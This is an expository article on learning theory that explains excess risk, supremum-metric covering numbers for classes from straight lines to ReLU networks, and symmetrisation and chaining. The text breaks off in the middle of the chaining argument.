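# Supremum-metric covering numbers, the excess risk of empirical minimisers, and guarantees for robust learning

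## What are the excess risk of an empirical minimiser and a covering number in the supremum metric?

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule that fits a sample of data also works on data outside the sample. An empirical minimiser is the model in a class with the smallest average loss on the sample. Its excess risk is how much larger its average loss is on the whole population than that of the best model in the class. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed for every function in the class to be within a given distance of at least one of them. In the supremum metric, the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values at any point. If a class has small covering numbers, its empirical minimiser has a small excess risk once the sample is large enough.

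### A learning problem with one feature

Suppose a forester wants to predict the share of a district's woodland that will burn this year from the district's dryness in spring, where both are measured from 0 to 1. The forester considers only straight lines that run from a height p at dryness 0 to a height q at dryness 1, with p and q between 0 and 1. Each pair (p, q) gives one predictor h.

A data point z is a pair (x, y) of dryness and burnt share, and the loss of h at z is the absolute error |h(x) − y|. For a fixed h, this loss is a function of z alone, which we write as f(z). The loss class F is the set of these functions for all candidate lines. Losses in general lie in [0, M], and M is 1 in the forester's problem.

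An unknown distribution P generates the districts. The risk of f is its average over P, written R(P, f). The forester cannot compute it, but has n independent draws z₁, …, zₙ from P and can compute the empirical risk

R(Pₙ, f) = (1/n) (f(z₁) + … + f(zₙ)),

where Pₙ is the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each sampled point. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns the member of F with the smallest empirical risk, the empirical minimiser f̂. Its excess risk is

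R(P, f̂) − inf R(P, f),

with the infimum, the greatest lower bound, running over F. The notation is that of Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*.

Definitions of excess risk vary. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, measures it against the best of all measurable functions, not only those in the class. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, splits this larger quantity into an estimation error, which is the excess risk defined above, and an approximation error, which is the gap in risk between the best function in the class and the best measurable function.

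As the class grows, the approximation error falls and the estimation error rises. Sutherland fits polynomials of rising degree to a small sample from a noisy cubic curve. A straight line is too simple to fit the curve well, and has a mean squared error of 1.71 on the sample and 1.22 on test data. The cubic gets 0.23 and 0.34. The polynomial of degree 14 gets 0.00 on the sample and 778,473.09 on test data. The degree-14 class contains the true curve, so its approximation error is zero and its excess risk is all estimation error.

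### Why one function at a time is not enough

Let f* be a function in F with the smallest risk. (If no function attains the infimum, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) Adding and subtracting empirical risks gives an exact identity:

R(P, f̂) − R(P, f*) = [R(P, f̂) − R(Pₙ, f̂)] + [R(Pₙ, f̂) − R(Pₙ, f*)] + [R(Pₙ, f*) − R(P, f*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because f̂ minimises the empirical risk. What remains is the amount by which the sample flatters f̂ plus the amount by which it is unfair to f*. Neither can exceed the largest gap between empirical and true averages anywhere in the class, so, as in Hur (2024), in *Empirical Processes*,

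excess risk ≤ 2 · sup |R(Pₙ, f) − R(P, f)|, with the supremum over all f in F.

The sample's unfairness to f* is easy to control. Nobody used the data to choose f*, so its losses on the sample are n independent numbers in [0, M]. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of a paper from 1963, bounds how far an average of such numbers strays from its mean, using nothing about them except their range. For one fixed f and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

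R(P, f) − R(Pₙ, f) ≤ M √(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

and the same holds with the two risks swapped. Logarithms are natural. With M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.012. According to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved on Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand supplied some missing factors.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to f̂ in the same way. The choice of f̂ depends on every point of the sample, so the values f̂(z₁), …, f̂(zₙ) are not independent. For example, suppose 1,000 predictors each guess ten fair coin tosses at random. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. When this happens, ERM returns a predictor with an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of one half. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each of the 1,000 predictors fixed in advance, but not for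 the one ERM returns, because ERM chose it for its results on the same sample.

The usual approach is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between empirical and true risk for all functions in F at once, so the bound holds for f̂ however the learner chose it.

### A finite class in full

Suppose F has a finite number of members, |F|. The argument uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give the argument with its constants.

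Allow each function a failure probability of δ/(|F| + 1). By Hoeffding's inequality, the true risk of any one function exceeds its empirical risk by more than

t = M √(log((|F| + 1)/δ) / (2n))

with at most that probability. This makes |F| bad events. Add one more, in which the empirical risk of f* exceeds its true risk by more than t. The |F| + 1 probabilities sum to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ none of the bad events happens. The sample then flatters f̂ by at most t and is unfair to f* by at most t, which gives

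excess risk ≤ 2t = M √((2/n) log((|F| + 1)/δ)).

For fixed δ, the error is of order M √(log |F| / n), so it depends on the number of functions |F| only through its logarithm and decreases as 1/√n with the sample size n.

With 1,000 functions, 10,000 samples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on excess risk is 0.045. Half of that, 0.022, bounds the gap for all 1,000 functions at once, which is less than twice the bound of 0.012 for a single function fixed in advance. A million functions would raise the bound on excess risk only to 0.058. Halving the bound takes four times as much data.

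Every class trained on a computer is technically finite, since the parameters occupy a finite number of bits, but the theorem's bound is still too loose to be useful for large networks. The same lecture notes consider a 100-megabyte network, which is 800 million bits, so log |F| is about 555 million. To guarantee an excess error of at most 0.2 with a probability of only one half, the bound requires about 28 billion samples. The bound is this loose because the union bound treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter as separate chances of failure, even though their errors are strongly correlated.

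### Covers and packings

Covering numbers exploit exactly this closeness. The supremum metric puts the distance between f and g at

‖f − g‖ = sup |f(z) − g(z)|, with the supremum over all points z of the domain.

A u-cover of F is a set of functions such that every member of F lies within distance u of one of them. The covering number N(F, u) is the size of the smallest u-cover, and its logarithm is the metric entropy of F at scale u. The covering number grows as u shrinks, and how fast it grows measures how rich the class is. Some authors require the cover to be a subset of F, but this makes little difference, since Hur shows that switching conventions changes u by at most a factor of two.

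Covers give upper bounds on richness, and packings give lower ones. A u-packing is a set of members of F that all lie more than u apart from one another; write D(F, u) for the size of the largest. Then

D(F, 2u) ≤ N(F, u) ≤ D(F, u).

The right-hand inequality holds because a largest u-packing is also a u-cover. If some function in F were more than u from every function in the packing, it could be added to the packing, which would then not be the largest. The left-hand inequality holds because two functions more than 2u apart cannot both lie within u of the same centre, so a u-cover needs at least one centre for each function in a 2u-packing.

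The gap between two of the forester's lines is largest at one end of the interval, so the distance between the lines (p, q) and (p′, q′) is the larger of |p − p′| and |q − q′|. Covering the lines therefore amounts to covering a unit square with smaller squares. For u = 0.1, let p and q each take the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Any height between 0 and 1 is within 0.1 of one of these values, so the resulting 25 lines form a cover. No smaller cover exists, because the 25 lines with heights drawn from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are all more than 0.2 apart, and no centre can be within 0.1 of two of them. The covering number at scale 0.1 is therefore 25.

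### From predictors to losses, and from a cover to a bound

The bound on excess risk concerns the loss class F, whereas the count of 25 concerns predictors. One condition connects them. Suppose the loss is Lipschitz in the prediction with constant L, meaning that moving the prediction by some amount moves the loss by at most L times that amount, whatever the true y. If two predictors h and g differ by at most u/L at every x, their losses differ by at most u at every z. So a (u/L)-cover of the class H of predictors becomes a u-cover of the losses:

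N(F, u) ≤ N(H, u/L).

The generalisation bound in the lecture notes *a short introduction to statistical learning theory* requires the same condition. Absolute error has L = 1, so the forester's 25 lines also cover the losses. Squared error has L = 2 when predictions and outcomes lie in [0, 1]. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·h(x)), common in classification with labels −1 and +1, has L = 1. No finite L works for the zero-one loss, because it jumps between 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one.

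Now replace F by a u-cover. Given any f in F, choose g in the cover within distance u. Swapping f for g changes the true risk by at most u and the empirical risk by at most u, because f and g are that close at every point, including the sampled ones. Hence the gap for f exceeds the gap for g by at most 2u. Applying the union bound to the N(F, u) functions of the cover (whose values also lie in [0, M]), in both directions, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

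excess risk ≤ 4u + M √((2/n) log(2 N(F, u)/δ)).

The bound is finite even if the learner is choosing among infinitely many functions. For the forester, with 10,000 districts and δ = 0.05, the bound is as follows.

| Scale u | Lines in the cover | Rounding cost 4u | Sampling error | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.037 | 0.437 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.048 | 0.088 |
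| 0.001 | 250,000 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 0.0001 | 25,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.064 | 0.065 |

A coarse cover loses accuracy, while a very fine one has the same fault as the plain union bound because it counts millions of nearly identical lines separately. Using a single scale loosens the bound only slightly for this small class, but much more for richer classes, where Dudley's entropy integral does better by combining all scales.

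The supremum metric can also be too strict. Consider the functions that equal 1 up to some threshold on the real line and 0 beyond it. Any two of them differ by 1 somewhere, however close their thresholds, so no finite cover exists at any scale below one half. Yet this class is very easy to learn, so infinite covering numbers in this metric do not show that learning is hard. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Hur quotes, bounds the largest gap over all thresholds by √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), or 0.014 at the forester's sample size. For ordinary risk, theorists often use weaker metrics that compare functions only at sampled points.

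### Where the ideas came from

Covering numbers, now a tool for learning, have their roots in work that Kolmogorov did in the 1930s and 1950s, according to *Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications* (2022). Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) then wrote an 84-page paper on the subject, *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*. They call the logarithm of a covering number entropy and the logarithm of a packing number capacity. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Kolmogorov originally asked whether functions of three or more variables are compositions of functions of fewer variables.

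The integral came out of the study of Gaussian processes, which are families of jointly normal random variables. Richard Dudley proved in 1967 that if a certain integral of the metric entropy is finite, the process has a version with continuous paths. Vladimir Sudakov proved the result used in learning theory, that the expected maximum of the process is at most a constant times the integral. Most people credited Dudley with both results. *Fifty years ago, a theorem by Xavier Fernique* (2024) recalls that soon after Sudakov's death in 2016, Dudley pointed out in print that Sudakov deserved credit for the bound. In *A Conversation with Dick Dudley*, an interview with Koltchinskii, Nickl and Rigollet (2019), Dudley said he had also edited the Wikipedia article on "Dudley's theorem" to correct this. He also mentioned useful conversations about metric entropy with Volker Strassen. He came across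 the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, the founders of statistical learning theory, because *Mathematical Reviews* needed a reviewer who knew some Russian.

This theory evaluates a model by its average loss on the population that produced the sample. Robust learning also requires a small worst-case loss over a specified set of altered distributions or inputs, some of which may involve points that the original population never produces.

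## How large are supremum-metric covering numbers for common function classes?

The excess-risk bound for a cover grows with the square root of log N(F, u), so a larger covering number means that more data is needed for the same bound. The covering number depends on the class and the domain but not on the distribution P, because the supremum is taken over every point of the domain, not just those P can produce. The same covering number therefore applies to the original population and to any altered version of it on the same domain. For common classes, it ranges from a few dozen to infinity.

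### Classes with a fixed number of parameters

Suppose a vector θ of d real numbers determines each loss function, and moving θ by a distance t changes the loss by at most Lt at every data point. Then a cover of the parameter set at scale u/L gives a cover of the losses at scale u. The covering number of the losses at scale u is therefore at most the number of balls of radius u/L needed to cover the parameter set, which is a region of d-dimensional space.

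Take the region to be a ball of radius W and let the small balls have radius r = u/L. The volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so N small balls can cover the region only if N r^d is at least W^d. For an upper bound, take a largest r-packing of the region, which is also an r-cover. The balls of radius r/2 around its points do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius W + r/2. Comparing volumes again gives

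(W/r)^d ≤ N ≤ (1 + 2W/r)^d.

Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, state a version of these bounds for any pair of norms and apply it to linear classifiers. Such a classifier gives a point x the score w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most W and x has length at most r₀. The scores of w and w′ differ most when x points along w − w′, and the difference there is r₀‖w − w′‖. The supremum metric on linear scores is therefore ordinary distance between weight vectors, multiplied by r₀. The hinge loss has Lipschitz constant 1, so

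N(F, u) ≤ (1 + 2Wr₀/u)^d.

With W = r₀ = 1, ten features and u = 0.1, the upper bound is 21¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹³, and the lower bound is 10¹⁰. The lower bound applies to the hinge losses as well as the scores, because the hinge loss is linear for scores between −1 and 1. The logarithms of the two bounds are only 30.4 and 23.0.

A class whose losses are Lipschitz in d bounded parameters has a covering number of order at most (D/u)^d, where the constant D depends on the size of the parameter set and on L. The forester's lines are the case d = 2, with a covering number of exactly (1/(2u))² whenever 1/(2u) is a whole number. The metric entropy is about d log(D/u). Halving u adds only 0.69d to the entropy, so the entropy grows more slowly than any power of 1/u.

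### Smooth functions

Suppose the forester now allows any curve on [0, 1] whose height changes by no more than the dryness does, that is, any curve with Lipschitz constant 1. No finite list of parameters describes this class, but a grid still covers it. Consider first the curves that start at height 0, and let u = 1/m for a whole number m.

Cut [0, 1] into m intervals of length u. The cover consists of zigzags that stay at 0 on the first interval and then, on each later interval, either climb or fall with slope 1. There are 2^(m−1) of them. To find a zigzag g close to a given curve h, build it from left to right:

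1. On the first interval h moves at most u away from 0, so g = 0 is within u of it.
2. Suppose g is within u of h at the start of a later interval. By the end of the interval h has moved by at most u, so its height there is within 2u of the height at which g started. If h ends at or above that height, let g climb by u. If h ends below it, let g fall by u. Either way, g is within u of h at the end.
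3. Inside the interval g moves as steeply as any curve in the class can, so the gap h − g changes in one direction only. It therefore stays between its values at the two ends, and both are within u of zero.

No smaller cover exists. If [0, 1] is divided into m − 1 equal intervals, each slightly longer than u, there are 2^(m−1) zigzags that either climb or fall on each interval. Any two differ by more than 2u at the end of the first interval where one climbs and the other falls, so the zigzags form a 2u-packing. The covering number is therefore exactly 2^(1/u − 1), which is 512 at u = 0.1 and about 6.3 × 10²⁹ at u = 0.01.

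If the curves may start at any height between 0 and 1, the cover needs zigzags from only a few starting heights. At u = 0.1, five starting heights and ten intervals give a cover of 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 functions, compared with 25 for straight lines. At u = 0.01, the cover has about 6.3 × 10³¹ functions, compared with 2,500 for lines. With 10,000 districts and heights clipped to [0, 1], the single-scale bound on the forester's excess risk never falls below about 0.16 for these curves, whereas it reached 0.061 for lines.

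The metric entropy of these curves is about 0.69/u, so the entropy exponent a is 1. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) obtained the general rule that functions on a d-dimensional cube with bounded derivatives up to order s have metric entropy of order u^(−d/s), so a = d/s.

The exponent comes from counting cells. Inside a cell of side t, a Taylor polynomial approximates such a function with an error of order t^s, so cells of side about u^(1/s) give an error of about u, and the cube contains about u^(−d/s) of them. Once the approximation in one cell is known, continuity leaves only a bounded number of choices in the next, just as the zigzag had two choices per interval. The logarithm of the number of approximations is therefore proportional to the number of cells.

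In high dimensions, these classes are very rich unless their functions are smooth enough to compensate. With ten inputs, halving u multiplies the metric entropy by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 when s = 1, but only by 2 when s = 10.

### Balls of Gaussian-kernel functions

Kernel methods with a Gaussian kernel use infinitely differentiable functions. The kernel is K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²), a bump of width σ around x′. Weighted sums of these bumps, and their limits, form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm of this space measures how large the weights are after allowing for overlap between bumps. The class to be covered is the ball of functions with norm at most r.

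Since s can be as large as one likes for such functions, the exponent d/s can be as close to zero as one likes, and the metric entropy should grow more slowly than any power of 1/u. Cucker and Zhou made this precise in their 2007 book on learning theory. In the form that Zhou and Liu quote, for a compact domain in d dimensions with diameter Δ and any u up to r/2,

log N ≤ d (32 + 640 d Δ²/σ²)^(d+1) (log(r/u))^(d+1).

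The logarithm of the covering number grows at order (log 1/u)^(d+1), faster than the d log(1/u) of a parametric class but slower than the power law of a class with finite smoothness. Lee and Raginsky use Cucker and Zhou's estimates for their example of a very large class.

The constant in the kernel formula is so large that the formula is useful only at very fine scales. Take one input in [0, 1], with σ = 1 and r = 1. At u = 0.01 the formula gives a metric entropy of at most 9.6 million. But every function in this ball has Lipschitz constant at most √2 and values between −1 and 1, so a cover by zigzag functions also works. With 100 starting heights and 142 intervals, it gives a metric entropy of at most 103. The kernel formula gives the smaller bound only when u is below about 6 × 10⁻⁹. A bound that grows slowly in 1/u can therefore still be large at the scales that matter for a sample of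 ordinary size.

### ReLU networks: the standard count

A neural network with ReLU units has finitely many parameters, so the volume argument applies. Each hidden unit computes max(0, w·x + b) from its inputs x, where w is its weight vector and b is its bias. Each layer of units feeds the next, and the last layer combines its inputs linearly into one output. Let S be the total number of weights and biases, and suppose each lies in [−B, B].

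Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, carry out the standard argument with explicit constants. Consider networks with q layers of weights, width at most W and inputs in the unit cube. If two of them have the same shape and no parameter differs by more than t, their outputs differ by at most

q (W + 1)^q B^(q−1) t

at every input. Rounding every parameter to a fine enough grid therefore produces a cover, and its size is the number of grid points per parameter, raised to the power S. For fixed q, W and B this gives a covering number of order at most u^(−S).

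Deeper networks require a much finer grid. With two layers of weights, W = 128 and B = 1, the factor in front of t is 33,282, and an accuracy of u = 0.01 requires 22 binary places per parameter. With sixty layers of width 60, the same accuracy requires 369. About 7 of these come from the accuracy itself, and nearly all the rest are needed because each layer can amplify the rounding errors of the layers before it.

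The resulting bound on the metric entropy is

log N(F, u) ≤ C W² q log((W + 1)^q B^q / u), with C = 30,

for u below 1/2. Here W²q is roughly the number of parameters, and the logarithm is the cost per parameter. Ou and Bölcskei also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, provided that the width and the depth are both at least 60. The extra cost of depth is therefore a property of the class, and a more careful proof could not remove it.

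Ou and Bölcskei prove their lower bound with an explicit family of functions. A network with about W²q parameters can produce every piecewise-linear function on [0, 1] with on the order of W²q corners, as long as the heights are small. Further layers can multiply those heights by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers added. Each corner can therefore take exponentially many well-separated heights, independently of the other corners. Ou and Bölcskei measure separation by the average gap between functions, and the largest gap is at least the average, so the lower bound also holds in the supremum metric.

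Some well-known bounds for networks assume a limit on the size of the weight matrices instead of counting parameters. Deng, Shen and Xiong list one from 2017 that gives metric entropy of order 1/u², so a = 2 regardless of the number of parameters. It applies to networks without biases and measures distance only at the sampled points.

### Rescaling and reordering hidden units

The grid counts parameter settings, but different settings can give the same function. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, used the fact that reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output. A layer of width w has w! orderings, and at least one puts the biases in decreasing order. It is therefore enough to cover the settings with decreasing biases, which fill only 1/w! of the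 volume of the parameter cube. For a network with several hidden layers, Shen's covering bound is the usual power u^(−S) divided by G, the product of the factorials of the layer widths.

In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) use a second redundancy, which reduces the exponent itself. For any λ > 0, max(0, λt) = λ max(0, t), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged.

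In a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, each hidden unit has d weights, a bias and one outgoing weight. We can scale the unit up until the largest of its d + 1 incoming numbers, in absolute value, is B or −B. This only shrinks the outgoing weight, so every parameter stays within the allowed range. To build a cover, we then need to record which incoming number reached the limit and with what sign, which is one of 2(d + 1) possibilities, and place a grid on the remaining d + 1 numbers instead of all d + 2. (If every incoming number is zero, the unit contributes nothing, and one extra grid point covers this case.) This removes one grid dimension per hidden unit, so the exponent falls from S to S − H, where H is the number of hidden units. In deeper networks, scaling up one layer affects the next, and Deng and colleagues choose all the factors together so that no parameter exceeds B.

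To combine the two redundancies, they choose a grid that reordering maps onto itself and keep one network from each set of grid points that are reorderings of one another. Most such sets have G members, but sets containing networks with identical hidden units have fewer, so dividing the number of grid points by G slightly undercounts the sets. Burnside's lemma, a formula for counting arrangements up to symmetry, gives the exact number, and the correction only enlarges the constant.

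The result is their Theorem 6. For one hidden layer of width w, with B at least 1 and inputs whose coordinates have absolute value at most R, where R ≥ 1, it reads

N(F, u) ≤ (192 R B³ d w / u)^(S−H) / w!, where S = (d + 2)w + 1 and H = w,

for every u up to 2B. With more hidden layers, the constant inside the bracket grows by a factor for each layer, H is the total number of hidden units, and G takes the place of w!.

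The theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks. Each filter in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image and produces one channel, so H counts channels, not individual units. A residual block adds its input to its output, which ties the scale of the output channels to that of the input, so only the inner channels count.

### What the reduction is worth at width 128

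Deng and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a hidden layer of 128 units at u = 0.01. Reordering divides the bound by 128!, which is about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵. Lowering the exponent by 128 multiplies the bound by a further 0.01¹²⁸ = 10⁻²⁵⁶, before counting any reduction in the constant.

These factors are very large, but the excess-risk bound depends on the logarithm of the covering number. The table gives the bound on log N(F, 0.01) for a single input and for the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, with B = R = 1 and the constant of Theorem 6 throughout.

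| Inputs d | Parameters S | Reduced exponent S − H | Neither symmetry | Reordering only | Reordering and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 257 | 5,665 | 5,169 | 3,285 |
| 784 | 100,609 | 100,481 | 2,150,930 | 2,150,434 | 2,147,697 |

Together, the two symmetries remove 42% of the metric entropy with one input and 0.15% with 784 inputs. Rescaling removes at most a fraction 1/k of the exponent, where k is the average number of incoming parameters per hidden unit, so this fraction is largest in narrow networks and in convolutional networks with small filters. In a deep network of constant width W, it is about 1/(W + 1), and the reduction from reordering is also small compared with the leading term. The new theorem therefore gives almost the same risk bounds for wide networks as the plain parameter count. Shen notes that all such bounds grow with S and can be vacuous for networks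 with far more parameters than data.

### Matching lower bounds for networks

Deng and colleagues also show that the exponent S − H is the right one. Part (a) of their Theorem 10 gives

N(F, u) ≥ (c/u)^(S−H)

for every u up to 2B. It requires every hidden layer to have at least two units or channels and the domain to contain a small cube. For networks that begin with a fully connected layer, a small ball is enough. The constant c depends on the architecture, on B and on the domain, but not on u.

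The proof uses a parameter setting at which S − H of the parameters change the output in independent ways. Varying those parameters over a grid near that setting gives on the order of u^(−(S−H)) well-separated functions.

This independence was checked numerically in nine architectures, with five random draws of the parameters for each. The hidden units were shifted so that sampled inputs fell on both sides of each unit's corner. The derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter were then computed at 8S inputs, and the rank of the resulting matrix gave the number of independent directions. With ReLU units the rank was S − H in every run. For example, it was 2,705 for a fully connected network with 2,817 parameters and 112 hidden units.

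The saving disappears for units that clip their input to the range from −1 to 1. Rescaling such a unit changes the height at which it levels off and therefore changes the function. When the inputs crossed both corners of the clipping function, the rank was S in every run. For general piecewise-linear units, the upper bound of Deng and colleagues accordingly keeps the exponent S, with division by G as the only remaining reduction.

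It is harder to determine whether the lower bound also contains the factor 1/G. Theorem 8 shows that it does for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit as u goes to zero, when the domain is a bounded connected region together with its boundary. Theorem 10(b) extends this to deeper networks that are generically identifiable, meaning that, apart from exceptional parameter settings, two settings give the same function only if reordering and rescaling turn one into the other. Nobody has yet determined which deep architectures satisfy this condition. Deng and colleagues prove that reordering and rescaling are the only sufficiently smooth transformations of the whole parameter space that preserve every network's function. This doesn't rule out hidden symmetries confined to some regions of the parameter space, which are known to occur in some networks.

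The three analyses of ReLU networks with bounded weights compare as follows. C and c are positive constants, and factors that do not depend on u are omitted, except G.

| Analysis | Upper bound on N(F, u) | Lower bound | Conditions for the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | u^(−S) / G | none | |
| Ou and Bölcskei | u^(−CS) | u^(−cS) | width and depth at least 60 |
| Deng and colleagues | u^(−(S−H)) / G | u^(−(S−H)), also divided by G for one hidden layer or under generic identifiability | hidden widths at least 2 |

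The results of Deng and colleagues and of Ou and Bölcskei are sharp in different senses. Deng and colleagues determine the exact exponent for a fixed network as u tends to zero, but they do not make explicit how the constant in their lower bound depends on width and depth. Ou and Bölcskei determine how the metric entropy grows with width, depth and B together, but only up to a constant factor, which is too coarse to distinguish S from S − H.

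Covering numbers also show how large a network must be to approximate a smooth class. Let F be a class of functions of smoothness s in d dimensions. If every function in F is within u of some network, then a u-cover of the networks is a 2u-cover of F, so the metric entropy of the networks must be at least of order u^(−d/s). That entropy is roughly proportional to the number of parameters S, so S must also be at least of this order, up to logarithmic factors. Deng and colleagues describe networks with bounded weights that come close to this limit. These have depth of order log(1/u) and width of order u^(−d/(2s)), and so about u^(−d/s) log(1/u) parameters.

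### A class with an infinite covering number

All these counts assume that a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly at every point. That fails for the threshold functions on the real line, and Zhou and Liu show that it also fails for intervals under the zero-one loss. Each classifier labels a real number 1 if it lies in an interval [a, b] and 0 otherwise. Any two different classifiers disagree at some point, where one has loss 1 and the other has loss 0, whatever the true label. Their losses are therefore at distance 1, so the covering number is infinite at every scale below one half, as it is for thresholds. At one half it is 1, because the constant function ½ is within one half of every loss.

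An interval has two parameters, like one of the forester's lines, but the volume argument does not apply because even a tiny move of an endpoint changes the loss from 0 to 1 at the points in between. However, intervals can produce at most 50,005,001 different labellings of a sample of 10,000 points, so the covering number is finite in a metric that compares functions only at the sampled points.

Replacing each jump with a ramp of slope t makes the covering number finite. If the endpoints lie in [0, 1], moving them by at most v changes the ramped function by at most tv, so a grid of (t/(2u))² pairs of endpoints covers the class at scale u. For t = 100 and u = 0.1 that is 250,000 functions, and the number needed grows without limit as the ramps become steeper. Two ReLU units can build one such ramp, and its slope depends on the size of their weights. Without the bound B on the weights, a ReLU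 class would contain ramps of every slope, and its covering number would be infinite at every scale below one half, even with outputs clipped to [0, 1].

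## How does the entropy integral bound the excess risk?

With a cover at a single scale, the learner must trade rounding cost against sampling error. Dudley's entropy integral avoids the trade by using covers at every scale together. It is the area under the square root of the metric entropy,

C(F) = ∫₀^∞ √(log N(F, u)) du,

and whenever it is finite, the empirical minimiser satisfies

expected excess risk ≤ 24 C(F) / √n.

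The integrand is zero once the scale u is large enough for one function to cover the whole class, so only small scales can make the integral infinite. This happens for classes that are rich enough, which need a modified bound. The proof replaces the unknown population with random signs, bounds the largest of finitely many random variables, and applies that bound once per scale.

### Replacing the population with random signs

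The sample's unfairness to f* averages to zero, because f* does not depend on the sample. Only the amount by which the sample flatters f̂ remains, so

expected excess risk ≤ E sup [R(P, f) − R(Pₙ, f)], with the supremum over f in F.

The right-hand side still contains the unknown population risk R(P, f). Symmetrisation removes it in three steps.

1. Imagine a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from P, independent of the first. The average loss of f on this "ghost sample" has mean R(P, f). The supremum of a mean is at most the mean of the supremum, so the right-hand side is at most E sup (1/n) Σ [f(z′ᵢ) − f(zᵢ)].
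2. Swapping zᵢ with z′ᵢ changes the sign of the i-th difference but not the joint distribution of the two samples. The expectation therefore stays the same if each difference is multiplied by an independent random sign σᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each.
3. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. This separates the ghost sample from the real one and leaves two terms with equal expectations.

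Each of the two terms is the Rademacher complexity of the class,

Rad(F) = E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ),

so the expected excess risk is at most 2 Rad(F). The Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit pure noise. It is 0 for a class with one function. It is ½ for a class that can take any pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, because some function then equals 1 exactly where the sign is positive.

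### The largest of finitely many variables

Write X(f) = (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) and hold the sample fixed, so that only the signs are random. A random variable X is subgaussian with variance proxy v if E exp(λX) ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every real λ, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance v. For a random sign times a constant c, the left-hand side is the average of exp(λc) and exp(−λc), which is at most exp(λ²c²/2). Multiplying over the n independent signs shows that X(f) − X(g) is subgaussian with variance proxy

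(1/n²) Σ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² ≤ ‖f − g‖² / n.

The right-hand inequality uses the supremum metric. The middle expression depends on the sample, but two functions within distance u of each other at every point of the domain are also within u at every sample point. One set of covers, fixed before the data are drawn, therefore works for every sample. A proof that uses the middle expression directly must build new covers for each sample and then average over samples or take the worst one.

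The finite-maximum lemma, which many texts attribute to Massart, says that if X₁, …, X_N are subgaussian with variance proxy v, then

E max Xᵢ ≤ √(2v log N).

The variables need not be independent. To prove the lemma, let λ > 0. By Jensen's inequality, exp(λ E max Xᵢ) is at most E exp(λ max Xᵢ). The exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of the N exponentials, so its expectation is at most N exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E max Xᵢ ≤ (log N)/λ + λv/2, and λ = √(2 log N / v) minimises the right-hand side.

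### What a single cover loses

Let g₀ be a function within some distance r of every member of F. For losses in [0, M], the constant M/2 is such a function, with r = M/2. Take a u-cover and clip its members so that they too lie within r of g₀, which never moves them further from F. Every X(f) differs by at most u from X(g) for some g in the cover, and X(g₀) has mean zero, so

Rad(F) ≤ u + r √(2 log N(F, u) / n).

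For a class with d bounded parameters, the metric entropy at scale u is about d log(1/u), and the best choice of u gives a bound of order √(d log(n/d) / n). Chaining gives √(d/n), so the logarithm is an artefact of using a single scale.

Using a single scale weakens the bound more for richer classes. For the forester's curves with Lipschitz constant 1 that start at height 0, log N(F, u) is at most 0.69/u. The best single scale then shrinks only as n^(−1/3), and the bound on expected excess risk is about 4.2 n^(−1/3), whereas chaining gives a rate of n^(−1/2).

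The bound is loose because its rounding term u allows for a leftover f − g that matches the random signs at every sampled point. For any one pair, X(f) − X(g) is typically no larger than u/√n. The largest leftover over the whole class exceeds that, because there are many pairs, but it is usually far below u. Chaining therefore rounds the leftovers themselves with a finer cover, and repeats this at smaller and smaller scales.

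### Chaining

Set r₀ = r and halve the radius at each step, so that rⱼ = r/2ʲ. At each level take a smallest rⱼ-cover, and write Nⱼ for its size and πⱼf for its member nearest to f. The cover at level 0 is the single function g₀. Then

f = g₀ + (π₁f − g₀) + (π₂f − π₁f) + … + (π_J f − π_{J−1}f) + (f − π_J f).

Since X is linear in f, X(f) is the sum of X over these pieces. Now bound each piece.

- *Size of a correction.* Both πⱼf and πⱼ₋₁f are close to f, so the distance between them is at most rⱼ + rⱼ₋₁ = 3rⱼ.
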